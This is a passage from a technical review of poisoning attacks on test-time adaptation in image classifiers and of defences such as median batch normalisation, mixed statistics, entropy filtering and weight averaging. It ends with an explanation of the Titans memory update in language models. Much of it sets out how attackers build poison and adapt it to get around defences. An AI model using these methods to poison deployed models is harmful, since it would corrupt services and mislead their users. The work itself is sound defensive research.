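*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists localised patches, faint patterns spread across an image, and geometric warps among common backdoor triggers. Nguyen and Nguyen tested one trigger of each type. The patch trigger sits in the four corners of the image, and the wave trigger is a faint ripple over the whole image. The attacker supplied half of each 200-image batch.

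The table shows the range of attack success rates across TENT, RPL, EATA, SAR and DeYO, another entropy-based method. RTTDP refers to the attack by Su and colleagues. Without an attack, at most 3.6% of triggered images received the target label.

| Benchmark | Trigger | Sample-wise attack | Adapted FCA | Adapted RTTDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Wave | 89.6–95.9% | 52.0–63.3% | 22.8–37.7% |
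| CIFAR-10-C | Patch | 79.3–93.3% | 50.2–59.0% | 32.7–60.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Wave | 66.9–81.5% | 43.7–54.5% | 30.2–41.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Patch | 88.0–93.5% | 71.0–80.8% | 64.8–77.8% |
| ImageNet-C | Wave | 95.2–97.0% | 86.7–96.0% | 37.1–54.1% |
| ImageNet-C | Patch | 88.5–92.5% | 72.0–85.7% | 21.0–32.7% |

A barely visible warp worked about as well, with success rates from 80.8% to 99.7%.

The two earlier attacks ignore the trigger, so unsurprisingly they succeeded less than 10% of the time in their original form. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore built their baselines by putting the original losses into their own scheme of practice batches. FCA's loss has no target label, so the scheme must supply one, and they don't explain how. The comparison tests the choice of loss more than it tests what the earlier attacks could do.

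The CIFAR results come from a small network, ResNet-32. Against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, the attack's success rate ranged from 37.2% to 76.1%, far below the headline figures. The attack also depends heavily on the attacker's share of the batch. The average success rate was about 60% when that share varied at random between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when it was usually close to 10%. DIA succeeded with far smaller shares on ImageNet-C, but its attacker had much more access.

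Of the defences, median BN left the attack's success rate at around 80%, while CoTTA's averaging cut it to about 13% until the attacker adjusted the images.

### How well the attack hides

Nguyen and Nguyen measure stealth in two ways that need no true labels. Both measures compare the model's behaviour on trigger-free images with and without the attack, and lower values mean the attack is better hidden. Entropy distribution drift (EDD) is the average distance the prediction entropies would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Augmentation disagreement inconsistency (ADI) is the change in how often the model labels an image and an altered copy of it differently.

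| Benchmark | Measure | Sample-wise attack | Adapted FCA | Adapted RTTDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | EDD | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10-C | ADI | 21.1 | 28.1 | 18.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | EDD | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ADI | 15.4 | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| ImageNet-C | EDD | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-C | ADI | 22.3 | 31.1 | 18.0 |

The adapted RTTDP attack is better hidden in every row of the table, but it also succeeds much less often, and an attack that changes less is easier to hide. Even so, it isn't a particularly good compromise, because adding the two losses gave a similar success rate on CIFAR-10-C with an EDD of 0.08 and an ADI of 5.8.

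On these two measures, the stealth loss barely improves stealth in the full attack. Adding it lowered EDD from 0.245 to 0.225 and left ADI at about 20. If ADI is in percentage points, as seems likely, a change of 20 points is large, and an operator who ran the same check would probably notice it.

On CIFAR-10-C, the sample-wise attack changed the distribution of predicted labels less than adapted FCA did. The KL divergence between the distributions with and without the attack was 0.006 for the sample-wise attack and more than 0.03 for adapted FCA. If the ten labels are equally common and the extra predictions all go to one of them, a divergence of 0.03 means that label's share rises from 10% to about 18%, and a divergence of 0.006 means it rises to about 13.4%. In one batch of 200, the smaller rise is 27 predictions instead of 20, which could easily be chance. Over ten batches, it is 268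 instead of 200, or about five standard deviations. An operator with steady traffic could still catch the attack by adding up the counts across batches, unless triggered images were rare. Nguyen and Nguyen didn't test a detector, and they acknowledge that other kinds of monitoring might work better.

### No evidence of a trigger stored in the weights

Nguyen and Nguyen describe the result as backdoor-like behaviour induced in a clean model, but their experiments don't show that the model remembers the trigger. The attack needs the attacker's images and the victim's image to be in the same batch, and every reported success is on such a batch.

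How the attacker builds the perturbations also suggests a same-batch effect. The attacker computes both losses on the initial model with its weights fixed, so the perturbations can influence a triggered image only through the shared BN statistics. Nguyen and Nguyen derive this path and call it the basis of the attack. The search doesn't reward lasting changes to the weights, and the model can't learn to associate the trigger with the target label from the submitted images, because they don't contain the trigger.

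This makes the attack harder to use than a backdoor, which an attacker can plant and then leave until the trigger appears. The sample-wise attacker doesn't know when a victim's image will arrive, so they must keep filling a large part of every batch that might contain one.

The service updates its weights on the attacker's images and keeps the changes, so the attack could have some lasting effect. As with DIA, measuring it would require a test after the attack has stopped, here by checking how often triggered images still receive the target label.

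## Defending the batch statistics

Going back to the frozen training statistics would prevent DIA and the sample-wise attack from exploiting the batch statistics, but it would also lose most of the benefit of adaptation. Wu and colleagues looked for compromises by blending the training statistics with those of the batch and by starting from a model trained to resist adversarial examples. Park and colleagues later replaced the batch mean with the median.

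### Mixing in the training statistics

Wu and colleagues normalise with a weighted average of the two sets of statistics:

$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_s + (1-\tau)\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \tau\sigma_s^2 + (1-\tau)\sigma_t^2$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ come from training, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ come from the test batch, and $\tau$ is the weight of the training statistics. The layer uses only the test batch statistics at $\tau = 0$ and only the training statistics at $\tau = 1$. Wu and colleagues reverse these two cases in one passage, but their appendix treats $\tau = 0$ as ordinary recomputed statistics, which agrees with the formula.

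Schneider and colleagues had recommended the same kind of average for very small batches. They counted the training statistics as 16 extra images, which gives a $\tau$ of only 0.07 in a batch of 200. Wu and colleagues settled on a $\tau$ of 0.6, which is equivalent to counting the training statistics as 300 extra images.

The average passes on a fraction $1-\tau$ of any shift in the batch mean, whether poisoned images or a corruption such as fog caused it. At $\tau = 0.6$, the attacker keeps 40% of their influence on the mean, and the network gets only 40% of the correction it needs for the corruption. A partial correction is apparently enough, since accuracy on ImageNet-C held up until $\tau$ passed 0.6 and fell steeply only beyond 0.7.

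Because DIA distorts mainly the last few BN layers, Wu and colleagues kept the average in the earlier layers and used only training statistics in the last 8 or 16 of the ResNet-50's 53 BN layers. Against the undefended model, an attack with 20 poisoned images in a batch of 200 succeeds every time. Using training statistics in the last 8 layers lowered that success rate by about 40 percentage points. The best combination of the two measures lowered it by about 50, so the average can't have contributed much more than 10 of those points.

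Even then, the attacker succeeds about half the time, and adding more poisoned images removes most of the defence's benefit. With 40 poisoned images, the combined defence lowered the success rate against the standard ResNet-50 by only about 20 points. An operator also has to choose $\tau$ and the number of protected layers without labelled examples of the corruption, a problem Wu and colleagues leave open.

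### Starting from an adversarially trained model

In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples and train the model to label them correctly. Wu and colleagues reasoned that such examples also disturb the batch statistics, so a model trained on them should learn to tolerate the disturbance. They tested two publicly available, adversarially trained ResNet-50s. They recomputed the BN statistics but did not update the weights, because updates could make a defence look better than it is.

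With 8 poisoned images in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C, the robust models lowered the attack success rate by about 80 points, but with 32, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. On the CIFAR benchmarks, robust models lowered the success rate with 32 poisoned images by about 60 to 70 points, but attacks with more poisoned images still succeeded. Adversarial training forces the attacker to submit several times as many images, which may help a lot if the service can limit how much of a batch one user supplies.

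The two approaches work well together. Setting $\tau$ to 0.6 on a robust model lowered the success rate of an attack with 20 poisoned images on ImageNet-C to about 20%.

Park and colleagues object that adversarial training requires access to the training process, which an operator adapting someone else's model doesn't have. The objection holds for a model already in service, but an operator still choosing a model can download a robust one, as Wu and colleagues did.

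### Replacing the mean with the median

Median batch normalisation (MedBN), which Park and colleagues presented at CVPR 2024, changes how each BN layer finds the centre of a channel. For the values $z$ in that channel, taken over all images and positions in the batch, it computes

$$\eta = \operatorname{med}\{z\}, \qquad \rho^2 = \operatorname{mean}\{(z-\eta)^2\}$$

and uses $\eta$ and $\rho^2$ where an ordinary layer would use the mean and variance. The centre is a median, but the spread is still a mean, namely the mean squared distance from that median. MedBN requires no retraining and fits into any adaptation method that recomputes BN statistics.

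The median is a more robust estimate of the batch's centre than the mean. If fewer than half of the values are poisoned, the median stays within the range of the benign values, while the mean can leave it. If the median were above every benign value, more than half of the batch would lie below it, which is impossible by the definition of a median.

In the earlier example, ten poisoned values of 10 among 190 benign ones moved the mean to 0.5. If the benign values follow a bell curve, the median moves only to about 0.07, because about 100 of the 190 benign values now fall below the midpoint of the batch. Centring on the median lets about 47% of the benign values pass a ReLU, compared with 31% when centring on the mean and 50% without poison.

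MedBN doesn't protect the spread in the same way. In this example $\rho$ is 2.43, slightly more than the ordinary standard deviation of 2.39, because squared distances are smallest when measured from the mean. A benign 1.0 becomes 0.38, which is better than the 0.21 from an ordinary layer but still far from its proper value. If the attacker raises the ten values from 10 to 100, the median doesn't move, but $\rho$ grows to about 22 and the benign 1.0 shrinks to 0.04. MedBN may still work because a larger spread, unlike a shifted centre, doesn't change which values are positive. With a learned shift of zero, the same values pass the ReLU, though they are smaller.

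### How well MedBN resists DIA

Park and colleagues ran DIA at corruption severity 5, with 100 search steps instead of the original 500. The attacker knows the defence and builds the poison with it in place. The table compares ordinary recomputed statistics, the mixing defence from Wu and colleagues, and MedBN. Each batch of 200 images contained 40 poisoned images for the CIFAR benchmarks and 20 for ImageNet-C.

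| Benchmark | Measure | No defence | Mixing | MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Attack success rate | 83.9% | 33.9% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Attack success rate | 91.8% | 16.6% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet-C | Attack success rate | 97.8% | 32.2% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Benign error rate | 31.0% | 28.0% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Benign error rate | 59.8% | 55.4% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet-C | Benign error rate | 81.5% | 77.3% | 69.7% |

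Mixing makes it much harder to force a chosen label onto one image, but it does little against an attacker who wants to increase errors overall. MedBN helps against both attacks. With MedBN, an attack meant to increase errors barely changes the error rate on benign images in ImageNet-C, but adds about 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C with 80 poisoned images, close to the limit in the robustness argument, succeeded 38% of the time against MedBN and 99% against ordinary BN.

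Park and colleagues also compared two schedules for the attack that degrades all predictions. In one, the model adapts to benign batches and then meets a single poisoned batch. In the other, every batch contains poison. The difference between them estimates the lasting effect that the original DIA experiments couldn't isolate. The table shows benign error rates on CIFAR-10-C. (The averages that Park and colleagues print for the second schedule don't match their own results for the 15 corruption types, so the last column averages those results directly.)

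| Method | Centre | One poisoned batch | Every batch poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | Mean | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Recomputed statistics | Median | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| TENT | Mean | 28.1% | 31.4% |
| TENT | Median | 20.3% | 20.8% |
| Running average of statistics | Mean | 21.7% | 24.1% |
| Running average of statistics | Median | 17.8% | 20.6% |

Statistics recomputed for each batch carry nothing over to the next, so poisoning earlier batches doesn't affect them. TENT's error rate is about 3 points higher when earlier batches were poisoned too, and this increase must come from its stored weights. The lasting effect is modest, but the poison wasn't designed to have one. With medians, the increase falls to about half a point, so protecting the statistics also protected the weights here.

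The running average starts with the training statistics and gives each new batch a weight of 20%. This reduces the effect of a single poisoned batch, but the average keeps part of the distortion, which builds up over repeated poisoned batches even when medians are used.

### An attack built on ordinary batch normalisation

MedBN did much worse in a 2026 test. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, the attacker optimises the poison on the initial model with ordinary BN layers and then submits it to a service that uses medians. On CIFAR-10-C, MedBN reduced the wave trigger's average success rate across the five adaptation methods from 92% to 80%, and the patch trigger's from 84% to 77%.

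Nguyen and Nguyen attribute the difference to gradient masking, in which a defence hides the information an attacker's optimiser needs without removing the weakness. A small change to a poisoned value leaves the median unchanged unless that value is the median, so an attacker who optimises through MedBN gets no gradient for moving the centre. Optimising through ordinary BN provides that gradient, and the resulting shift in the features also moves the median.

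This account covers only one of the two ways in which poison acts. For a target value $t$ and a poisoned value $x$ that isn't the median, the derivative under MedBN is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\frac{t-\eta}{\rho}\right) = -\frac{1}{n\rho}\cdot\frac{(t-\eta)(x-\eta)}{\rho^2}$$

This has the same form as the derivative for ordinary BN, but without the term for the change in the mean. The term for the spread remains, so the attacker's optimiser still gets a gradient for changing the spread, but none for moving the mean.

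The results from Park and colleagues don't rule out masking. As far as they describe their attacks, the optimiser always worked through the median layers. They also tried an adaptive attack that keeps the median of the poisoned values close to that of the benign ones. Against TENT with MedBN on CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 18% for the plain attack. Because the adaptive attack did worse than the plain one, its low success rate is weak evidence that a well-adapted attacker would fail.

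But the 2026 test doesn't isolate masking either. By default, the sample-wise attacker supplies 100 of the 200 images, while the argument that the median is robust assumes the attacker supplies fewer than half. At exactly half, a coordinated shift can move the median as far as the mean. For example, if all values in a channel follow the same bell curve and the attacker raises their half by 1, the mean rises by 0.5 and, by symmetry, so does the median. The victims' images also carry a trigger, whereas DIA's target is unmodified. To separate these explanations, someone would have to build poison on ordinary BN, use it for 5% to 20% of a batch, and test it against MedBN with an unmodified target.

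### What the defences cost without an attack

These defences also affect accuracy on corrupted images when nobody is attacking, and adversarially trained models often do well. Without adaptation, the two robust ResNet-50s were about 10 points less accurate than the standard one on ImageNet-C, but recomputing the statistics closed the gap. At severity 5 they were about 10 points more accurate than the standard model. One robust model also beat the standard model by about 5 points on CIFAR-10-C, but the robust models did worse on CIFAR-100-C.

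The loss of accuracy from adversarial training is clearer on uncorrupted images. A standard wide ResNet classifies 94.8% of CIFAR-10 correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones that Wu and colleagues tested classified 87.0% to 88.3% correctly. Adapting these three with TENT raised their accuracy to between 88.4% and 92.8%.

For mixing and medians, Park and colleagues measured the following error rates on unpoisoned images at severity 5:

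| Benchmark | Recomputed statistics | With mixing | With MedBN | TENT | TENT with MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 14.9% | 15.3% | 15.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40.1% | 41.7% | 40.8% | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 66.6% | 66.6% | 69.6% | 61.1% | 68.4% |

Park and colleagues call MedBN's loss of accuracy negligible. That is fair for CIFAR-10-C but not for TENT on ImageNet-C, where using medians raises the error rate by more than 7 points. TENT with MedBN makes more mistakes than a model that recomputes ordinary batch statistics without updating any weights, so on this benchmark the defence cancels the whole gain from TENT's updates.

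Making the spread robust as well reduces accuracy much more. Park and colleagues tried measuring it with the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C then succeeded only 3% of the time, but the error rate on unpoisoned ImageNet-C images rose to 85.1%, roughly that of a model with no adaptation. Part of this loss may be avoidable. For a bell curve, the median absolute deviation is only about two thirds of the standard deviation, and their formula omits the usual correction factor of 1.48, so the normalised values would be too large for the rest of the network.

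## Filtering, averaging and resetting the weight updates

Medians and mixed statistics limit how much a poisoned sample can affect the rest of its batch. To limit lasting harm, a service also has to control the gradient step or what happens to the weights after it. Su and colleagues tested four ways of doing this, all taken from existing adaptation methods. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that work on stable adaptation has typically dealt with noisy, correlated or scarce inputs, not deliberately perturbed ones. The older safeguards may therefore have gaps that an attacker could exploit. The paper proposes a defence against deliberate perturbations that operators can wrap around existing methods.

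### How each defence changes an update

An entropy filter removes uncertain images from the loss. The version Su and colleagues tested keeps an image only if the entropy of its prediction is below $0.05\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, which is 0.115 for ten classes. If the nine other classes share the remaining probability equally, the leading class needs a probability of about 98.4% for the image to pass. The entropy gradient on the leading logit is then about 0.10, compared with 0.64 at its peak, so each image that passes can move the weights only a little.

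The second defence makes altered copies of each image, for example by flipping or blurring it, and trains the model to give the copies and the original the same prediction. A common way is to average the predictions on the copies into a soft label $q$ and use it in a cross-entropy loss. The gradient on the logit of class $j$ is then $p_j - q_j$. Suppose the model assigns "dog" a probability of 99% on a poisoned picture of a cat, but the alterations disrupt the perturbation and the copies average only 50% for "dog". This loss pushes the dog logit down with a gradient of 0.49, whereas entropy minimisation would have pushed it up slightly. If the perturbation still works on the altered copies, their predictions match the original's and the loss does not correct the mistake.

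Weight averaging keeps a second, slower copy of the model:

$$\bar\theta_t = m\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-m)\,\theta_t, \qquad m = 0.999$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights that the gradient steps change, and $\bar\theta_t$ is their exponential moving average. The averaged model's predictions are the training targets for the model with weights $\theta_t$. Each new set of weights contributes only 0.1% to the average, so a poisoned batch has little immediate effect on these targets.

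Stochastic restoration gives every weight a 1% chance of returning to its original value after each step. If poison pushes a weight by the same amount $g$ at every step, the weight's average displacement settles at $0.99g/0.01 = 99g$. Restoration therefore limits the damage a long attack can build up, but doesn't eliminate it while the attack continues.

### The ablation on CIFAR-10-C

Su and colleagues started from plain entropy minimisation and added the defences one after another. The table gives benign error rates under BLE, which makes the model confident in wrong labels, and NHE, which makes it uncertain. Half the images in the stream were poisoned.

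| Defences added to entropy minimisation | BLE | NHE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Filter | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Filter and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Filter, augmentation and averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All four | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Restoration alone | 29.7% | 50.7% |

An unadapted model has an error rate of 43.8%, and plain entropy minimisation without an attack has 19.7%.

The filter alone more than halved the error rate under NHE, because an image whose probability is spread over nine wrong classes has an entropy near 2.2, almost 20 times the limit. A good BLE image has an entropy close to zero and passes. The filter can even increase the poison's share of the images the model learns from. If half of a batch is poisoned, and every poisoned image passes but only half of the benign ones do, two thirds of the remaining images are poisoned. Under BLE, the filtered model still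 made more mistakes than a model with no adaptation.

It is less clear why NHE still does so much damage to the filtered model. Some of its images probably end up confidently misclassified instead of uncertain. The penalty that keeps poisoned features ordinary may contribute to this. It made hardly any difference against TENT, but it raised the error rate under NHE from 21.9% to 29.7% for EATA and from 19.5% to 24.6% for SAR, both of which filter by entropy. But the evidence is mixed. When Su and colleagues gave TePA's high-entropy poison the same penalty and an updated surrogate, the error rate rose by 5 points for TENT but fell by 2 for EATA. They suggest that the improved poison had become too uncertain to pass EATA's filter.

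Su and colleagues added the defences one after another. Augmentation improved the result under BLE by 22 points, more than any other defence. Averaging then improved it by another 3.8 points under BLE and 0.3 under NHE. They call both "very effective", but this experiment supports that only for augmentation, because they never tested averaging by itself and there was little damage left to prevent when they added it.

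Restoration "alone" must mean restoration added to entropy minimisation. Without weight updates there would be nothing to restore, and the error rate would be the same under both attacks. Restoration did better than the filter against BLE and worse against NHE, which makes sense because it doesn't depend on how confident the poisoned predictions are. Adding it to the other three defences raised the error rates slightly, though the differences are too small to mean much.

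The ablation has no results for the defended models without an attack, so we can't tell from it how much useful adaptation they retain. In the experiments by Rifat and colleagues, recomputing the statistics without updating the weights gave an error rate of 20.0% on CIFAR-10-C, while TENT had an error rate of 19.7%, the same as in the ablation. If the two set-ups are comparable, the best-defended model under attack is about as accurate as one that never updates its weights, and an operator could get similar accuracy with less computation by switching the updates off.

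CoTTA, which combines augmentation, averaging and restoration, is a stronger case for continuing to update the weights. Even under the BLE attack, its error rate was 18.1%, lower than with recomputed statistics alone. Some of that advantage may come from combining predictions on several altered copies of each image, which would help even if the weights stayed fixed.

### Adversarial training and input processing

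Cong and colleagues tried four other defences against their own attack, TePA. They sent 100 poisoned images to a ResNet-18 adapted by test-time training (TTT), then measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with severe fog. They report similar trends for the other adaptation methods.

Cong and colleagues write in their introduction that none of the four defences works, but in their conclusion they write that adversarial training prevents the damage and lowers accuracy. Their measurements support the second statement. After adversarial training, accuracy no longer fell as the poisoned images arrived, but it was lower to begin with. They suspect that the adversarial examples had harmed the feature extractor.

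They generated the training examples with a shortened version of the attack, using two rounds of five steps for each rotation angle instead of three rounds of 20. Even so, each pass over the training data took about 13 times as long as usual. They conclude that the method is unrealistic for larger models. Wu and colleagues avoided the extra training time by downloading already-trained models, but those models had been trained to resist ordinary adversarial examples, not images designed to raise TTT's rotation loss.

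The other three defences process each image before the model receives it:

- Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value in 4 or 2 bits instead of 8. With 4 bits, neighbouring levels are 17/255 apart, so a perturbation of up to 32/255 can easily survive the rounding. With 2 bits, the gap is 85/255 and rounding should erase many of the changes, but accuracy still fell as more poison arrived.
- JPEG compression at quality settings of 90, 50 and 10 didn't stop the damage either. Accuracy was lower at lower quality. The service can't tell which images are poisoned, so it has to compress everyone's, and some of the loss may come from the compression itself.
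- Random resizing and padding enlarges each 32-pixel image to a random size of up to 40 pixels and adds a border of zeros. This also failed to reduce the damage.

The last failure isn't surprising, because TePA's search includes random resizing. All three defences change only the input, and the model still learns from whatever poison survives. The augmentation defence goes further by using disagreement between altered copies to correct the prediction. But it also depends on the alterations disrupting the poison, so an attacker may be able to prepare for them by including them in the search, as TePA does with resizing.

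### The 2026 tests of filtering and averaging

Nguyen and Nguyen tested filtering and averaging against their sample-wise attack, which is meant to make the model misclassify only images with a trigger. They found that the attacker's images had lower entropy than benign ones, so an entropy filter would let them through. On the CIFAR benchmarks, the attack succeeded more often against the two filtering methods, EATA and SAR, than against TENT. On CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger, for example, its success rate was 90.2% against EATA, 95.9% against SAR and 89.6% against TENT. On ImageNet-C, its success rate against the filtering methods was at most four percentage points lower than against TENT.

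They take these rates to confirm that low entropy defeats the filter. But the attack would probably have succeeded even if the filter had caught every poisoned image. Like DIA, it works mainly through the shared batch statistics, which the filter doesn't protect. Low entropy matters more for attacks such as BLE that have to change the weights.

It isn't clear why the sample-wise images have such low entropy. Nguyen and Nguyen say the search reduces uncertainty to ensure success, but neither of its two losses directly rewards a confident prediction on the images the attacker submits.

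CoTTA was much more effective than the filters. The attack succeeded 13.6% of the time with the wave trigger and 13.0% with the patch trigger, compared with 3.1% and 2.5% when there was no attack. Nguyen and Nguyen then applied blurs, crops, flips and similar changes to the attacker's images, and the success rates rose to 41.4% and 41.6%. They hadn't optimised the attack against CoTTA's averaging, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. Even against the altered images, CoTTA stopped more than half of the attacks, while the five other methods stopped between 4% and 21% on the same benchmark.

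Nguyen and Nguyen present this as a test of weight averaging. They argue that the average smooths out "brittle noise", while images that withstand augmentation produce consistent gradients that accumulate in the average. That would make sense for an attack on the weights, but this attacker optimises the poison on the initial model, using its batch statistics. CoTTA's averaged weights stay close to the initial ones, and its BN layers still compute statistics from the shared batch. Averaging alone should therefore leave the attack intact, and might even help it by keeping the model similar to the one the attacker used.

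CoTTA's protection more likely comes from the altered copies. Changing the attacker's images could weaken the particular shift in batch statistics that the attack relies on, and poison that withstands such changes would regain some of its effect, as it did here. Testing this would require running CoTTA with averaging but no augmentation, and then with augmentation but no averaging.

The rise from 13% to 41% also weakens the evidence from the CIFAR-10-C ablation. Su and colleagues describe a search for NHE and BLE that includes no altered copies, so the low error rates with augmentation were measured against an attacker who did not account for the defence. NHE and BLE might do considerably more damage if the attacker also optimised the poison over flipped and blurred versions.

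### What slower updates cost

Su and colleagues say that averaging stops the model from "updating too quickly". But averaging slows useful updates as much as harmful ones, and restoration erases both at the same rate. Suppose one batch shifts the weights and no later batch shifts them back. The next table shows how much of that shift has reached the averaged weights when only averaging is used, and how much is expected to remain in the weights when only restoration is used.

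| Batches since the shift | Reached the average | Remains under restoration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 90% |
| 50 | 5% | 61% |
| 100 | 10% | 37% |
| 500 | 39% | 1% |

In the usual CIFAR-10-C stream, each type of corruption lasts for 10,000 images, or 50 batches of 200. Even if the fast weights adapted to fog immediately, the averaged weights would move only 5% of the way toward them before the next corruption began. Moving halfway would take 693 batches, which is almost the entire stream. Recomputed statistics respond within a single batch, so a service that averages its weights relies on them even more for quick adaptation, but they remain open to same-batch attacks.

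Averaging works best against short attacks. If the fast weights recover after ten poisoned batches, the average has moved by at most 1% of the shift. A longer attack gives the average time to follow the fast weights. When Su and colleagues spread NHE poison evenly over the CIFAR-10-C stream, CoTTA's error rate rose by 1.1 points. It rose by 4.7 points when they concentrated the same amount of poison in part of the stream, perhaps because there were fewer benign batches in between to pull the weights back. Harm that does reach the average also fades slowly, because each update still moves the average only 0.1% of the way toward the fast weights.

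With restoration, half of any useful change is gone after 69 batches unless the model learns it again. This matters little while conditions stay the same, because new benign images keep supplying similar updates, but a service that sees fog only occasionally would benefit from remembering its earlier adaptation. A full reset, such as the one SAR performs when average entropy drops too low, removes all the adaptation at once. Very confident poison such as BLE might trigger that reset, which would limit the damage but also let an attacker repeatedly erase what the model had learned. Su and colleagues don't report how often SAR reset itself.

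How much filtering slows learning depends on the images. If severe corruption leaves few predictions above 98% confidence, the model learns slowest when it has the most to learn, and each accepted image gives only a small gradient. Slower learning can still produce better results. Without an attack, EATA's error rate was lower than TENT's on both CIFAR benchmarks, and little more than half on CIFAR-100-C, although EATA has safeguards besides the filter.

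Augmentation doesn't have to shrink useful updates, but it takes more computing. With eight altered copies per image, the service has to run nine images through the network instead of one. If it waits for those results before it answers, users wait longer. Adversarial training, by contrast, does nearly all of its extra computing before deployment and adds no work for each test image.

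## How language-model memories write surprising tokens

Developers of a language model with a surprise-driven memory train the rest of the model to work with the memory's changes, whereas TENT and similar methods change a classifier in ways its training never prepared it for. The main example here is the design in *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), developed at Google Research.

### Storing text in a matrix

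A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector of numbers. Most current models are transformers, which relate tokens through attention. For each token, attention computes a key, a value and a query. The key works like a label, the value is the content filed under it, and the query is used to search for matching labels. The model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens and compares each new query with every key, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length.

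A cheaper approach keeps a single matrix $M$ of fixed size. The model reads from it by computing $Mq$ for a query $q$, and the simplest way to write to it is to add $v k^\top$ for each key $k$ and value $v$. If the matrix was empty and $k$ has length 1, reading with $q = k$ returns exactly $v$. But writing the same pair twice returns $2v$, and a new value for an old key piles up on top of the old one. The delta rule avoids this by writing only the error:

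$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

With keys of length 1, as in *KDA+* (2026), a $\beta_t$ of 1 replaces the old value completely, and a $\beta_t$ of 0.5 moves it halfway to the new one. If the matrix already returns the right value, the update doesn't change the matrix.

*Gated Delta Networks* (2024) adds a forget gate, which shrinks the whole matrix by a single factor before each correction. Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate factor for each channel of the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that these separate factors let the model clear some stored content and keep the rest.

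### The Titans update rule

Titans replaces the matrix with a small neural network $\mathcal{M}$, whose weights are the memory. For a token with vector $x_t$, the model computes $k_t = x_t W_K$ and $v_t = x_t W_V$, where $W_K$ and $W_V$ come from training and stay fixed during use. The memory's task is to return the value when given the key, so its loss is

$$\ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t) = \left\|\mathcal{M}_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t\right\|^2$$

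After each token, the memory changes as follows:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad \mathcal{M}_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{M}_{t-1} + S_t$$

- The gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the "surprise" of the current token, and $\theta_t$ sets how strongly the memory responds to it.
- The momentum term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ repeats part of the previous update.
- The forgetting term $\alpha_t$ is the share of the old memory that the update erases, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

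Behrouz and colleagues describe surprise as the gradient with respect to the input, but the update only makes sense if the gradient is with respect to the memory's weights. For a matrix memory $M$ with key $k$ and correct value $v$, that gradient is $2(Mk-v)k^\top$. Titans scales its keys to length 1, so the size of the gradient would be twice the distance between the value the memory returned and the correct one. This gradient keeps growing with the error, unlike TENT's, which vanishes when a prediction is completely uncertain.

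But a large gradient doesn't guarantee a large update. The model computes $\theta_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ from the token itself, using weights learned in training, so it can learn to give some kinds of token a tiny step size even when the memory predicts them very badly.

Surprise in this sense also differs from how unlikely the next word is, because the loss compares two projections of the same token and doesn't include the next one. *Titans + MIRAS*, a post on Google's research blog (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), gives the example of a banana peel turning up in a financial report. The example is useful for intuition, but a word that is unlikely in its context may still have a key for which the memory returns nearly the right value.

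### One token, from writing to reading

Suppose a long document contains the sentence "The conference has moved to Lisbon." In the main version of Titans, called Memory as a Context, the model divides the text into segments and handles each in turn:

1. It queries the memory with the new segment and places the results in front of the segment, together with some fixed vectors learned in training.
2. It applies attention to all of this. The vector for "Lisbon" can now carry information about the conference.
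3. It computes a key and a value from that vector, and the memory returns its current answer for the key.
4. It updates the memory with the rule above.
5. Many segments later, a question about the conference produces a query similar to the stored key. The memory returns something close to the stored value without changing its weights, and the rest of the network can use that to predict "Lisbon".

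Suppose a matrix memory starts empty, with $\theta = 0.25$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0$. It returns 0 for the key of "Lisbon", so the first update stores half of the correct value. If the memory already predicts the next tokens perfectly and their keys are unrelated to that of "Lisbon", they add no surprise. Momentum still adds a quarter of the value, then an eighth, and the total approaches the full value. If each later token erases 1% of the memory, 37% of the value is left after 100 tokens. A query whose cosine similarity with the key is 0.8 retrieves four fifths of what is left, or about 30% of the full value.

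The example also raises a doubt about momentum. According to the Google post, momentum helps the memory capture relevant tokens that follow a surprising one, even if they aren't surprising themselves. But in a matrix memory, $S_{t-1}$ contains only the updates from earlier tokens. Repeating those updates strengthens "Lisbon" but doesn't help store the tokens after it, unless their keys are similar. A deeper memory shares its weights between associations, so repeating the updates there could also affect what it stores for later tokens.

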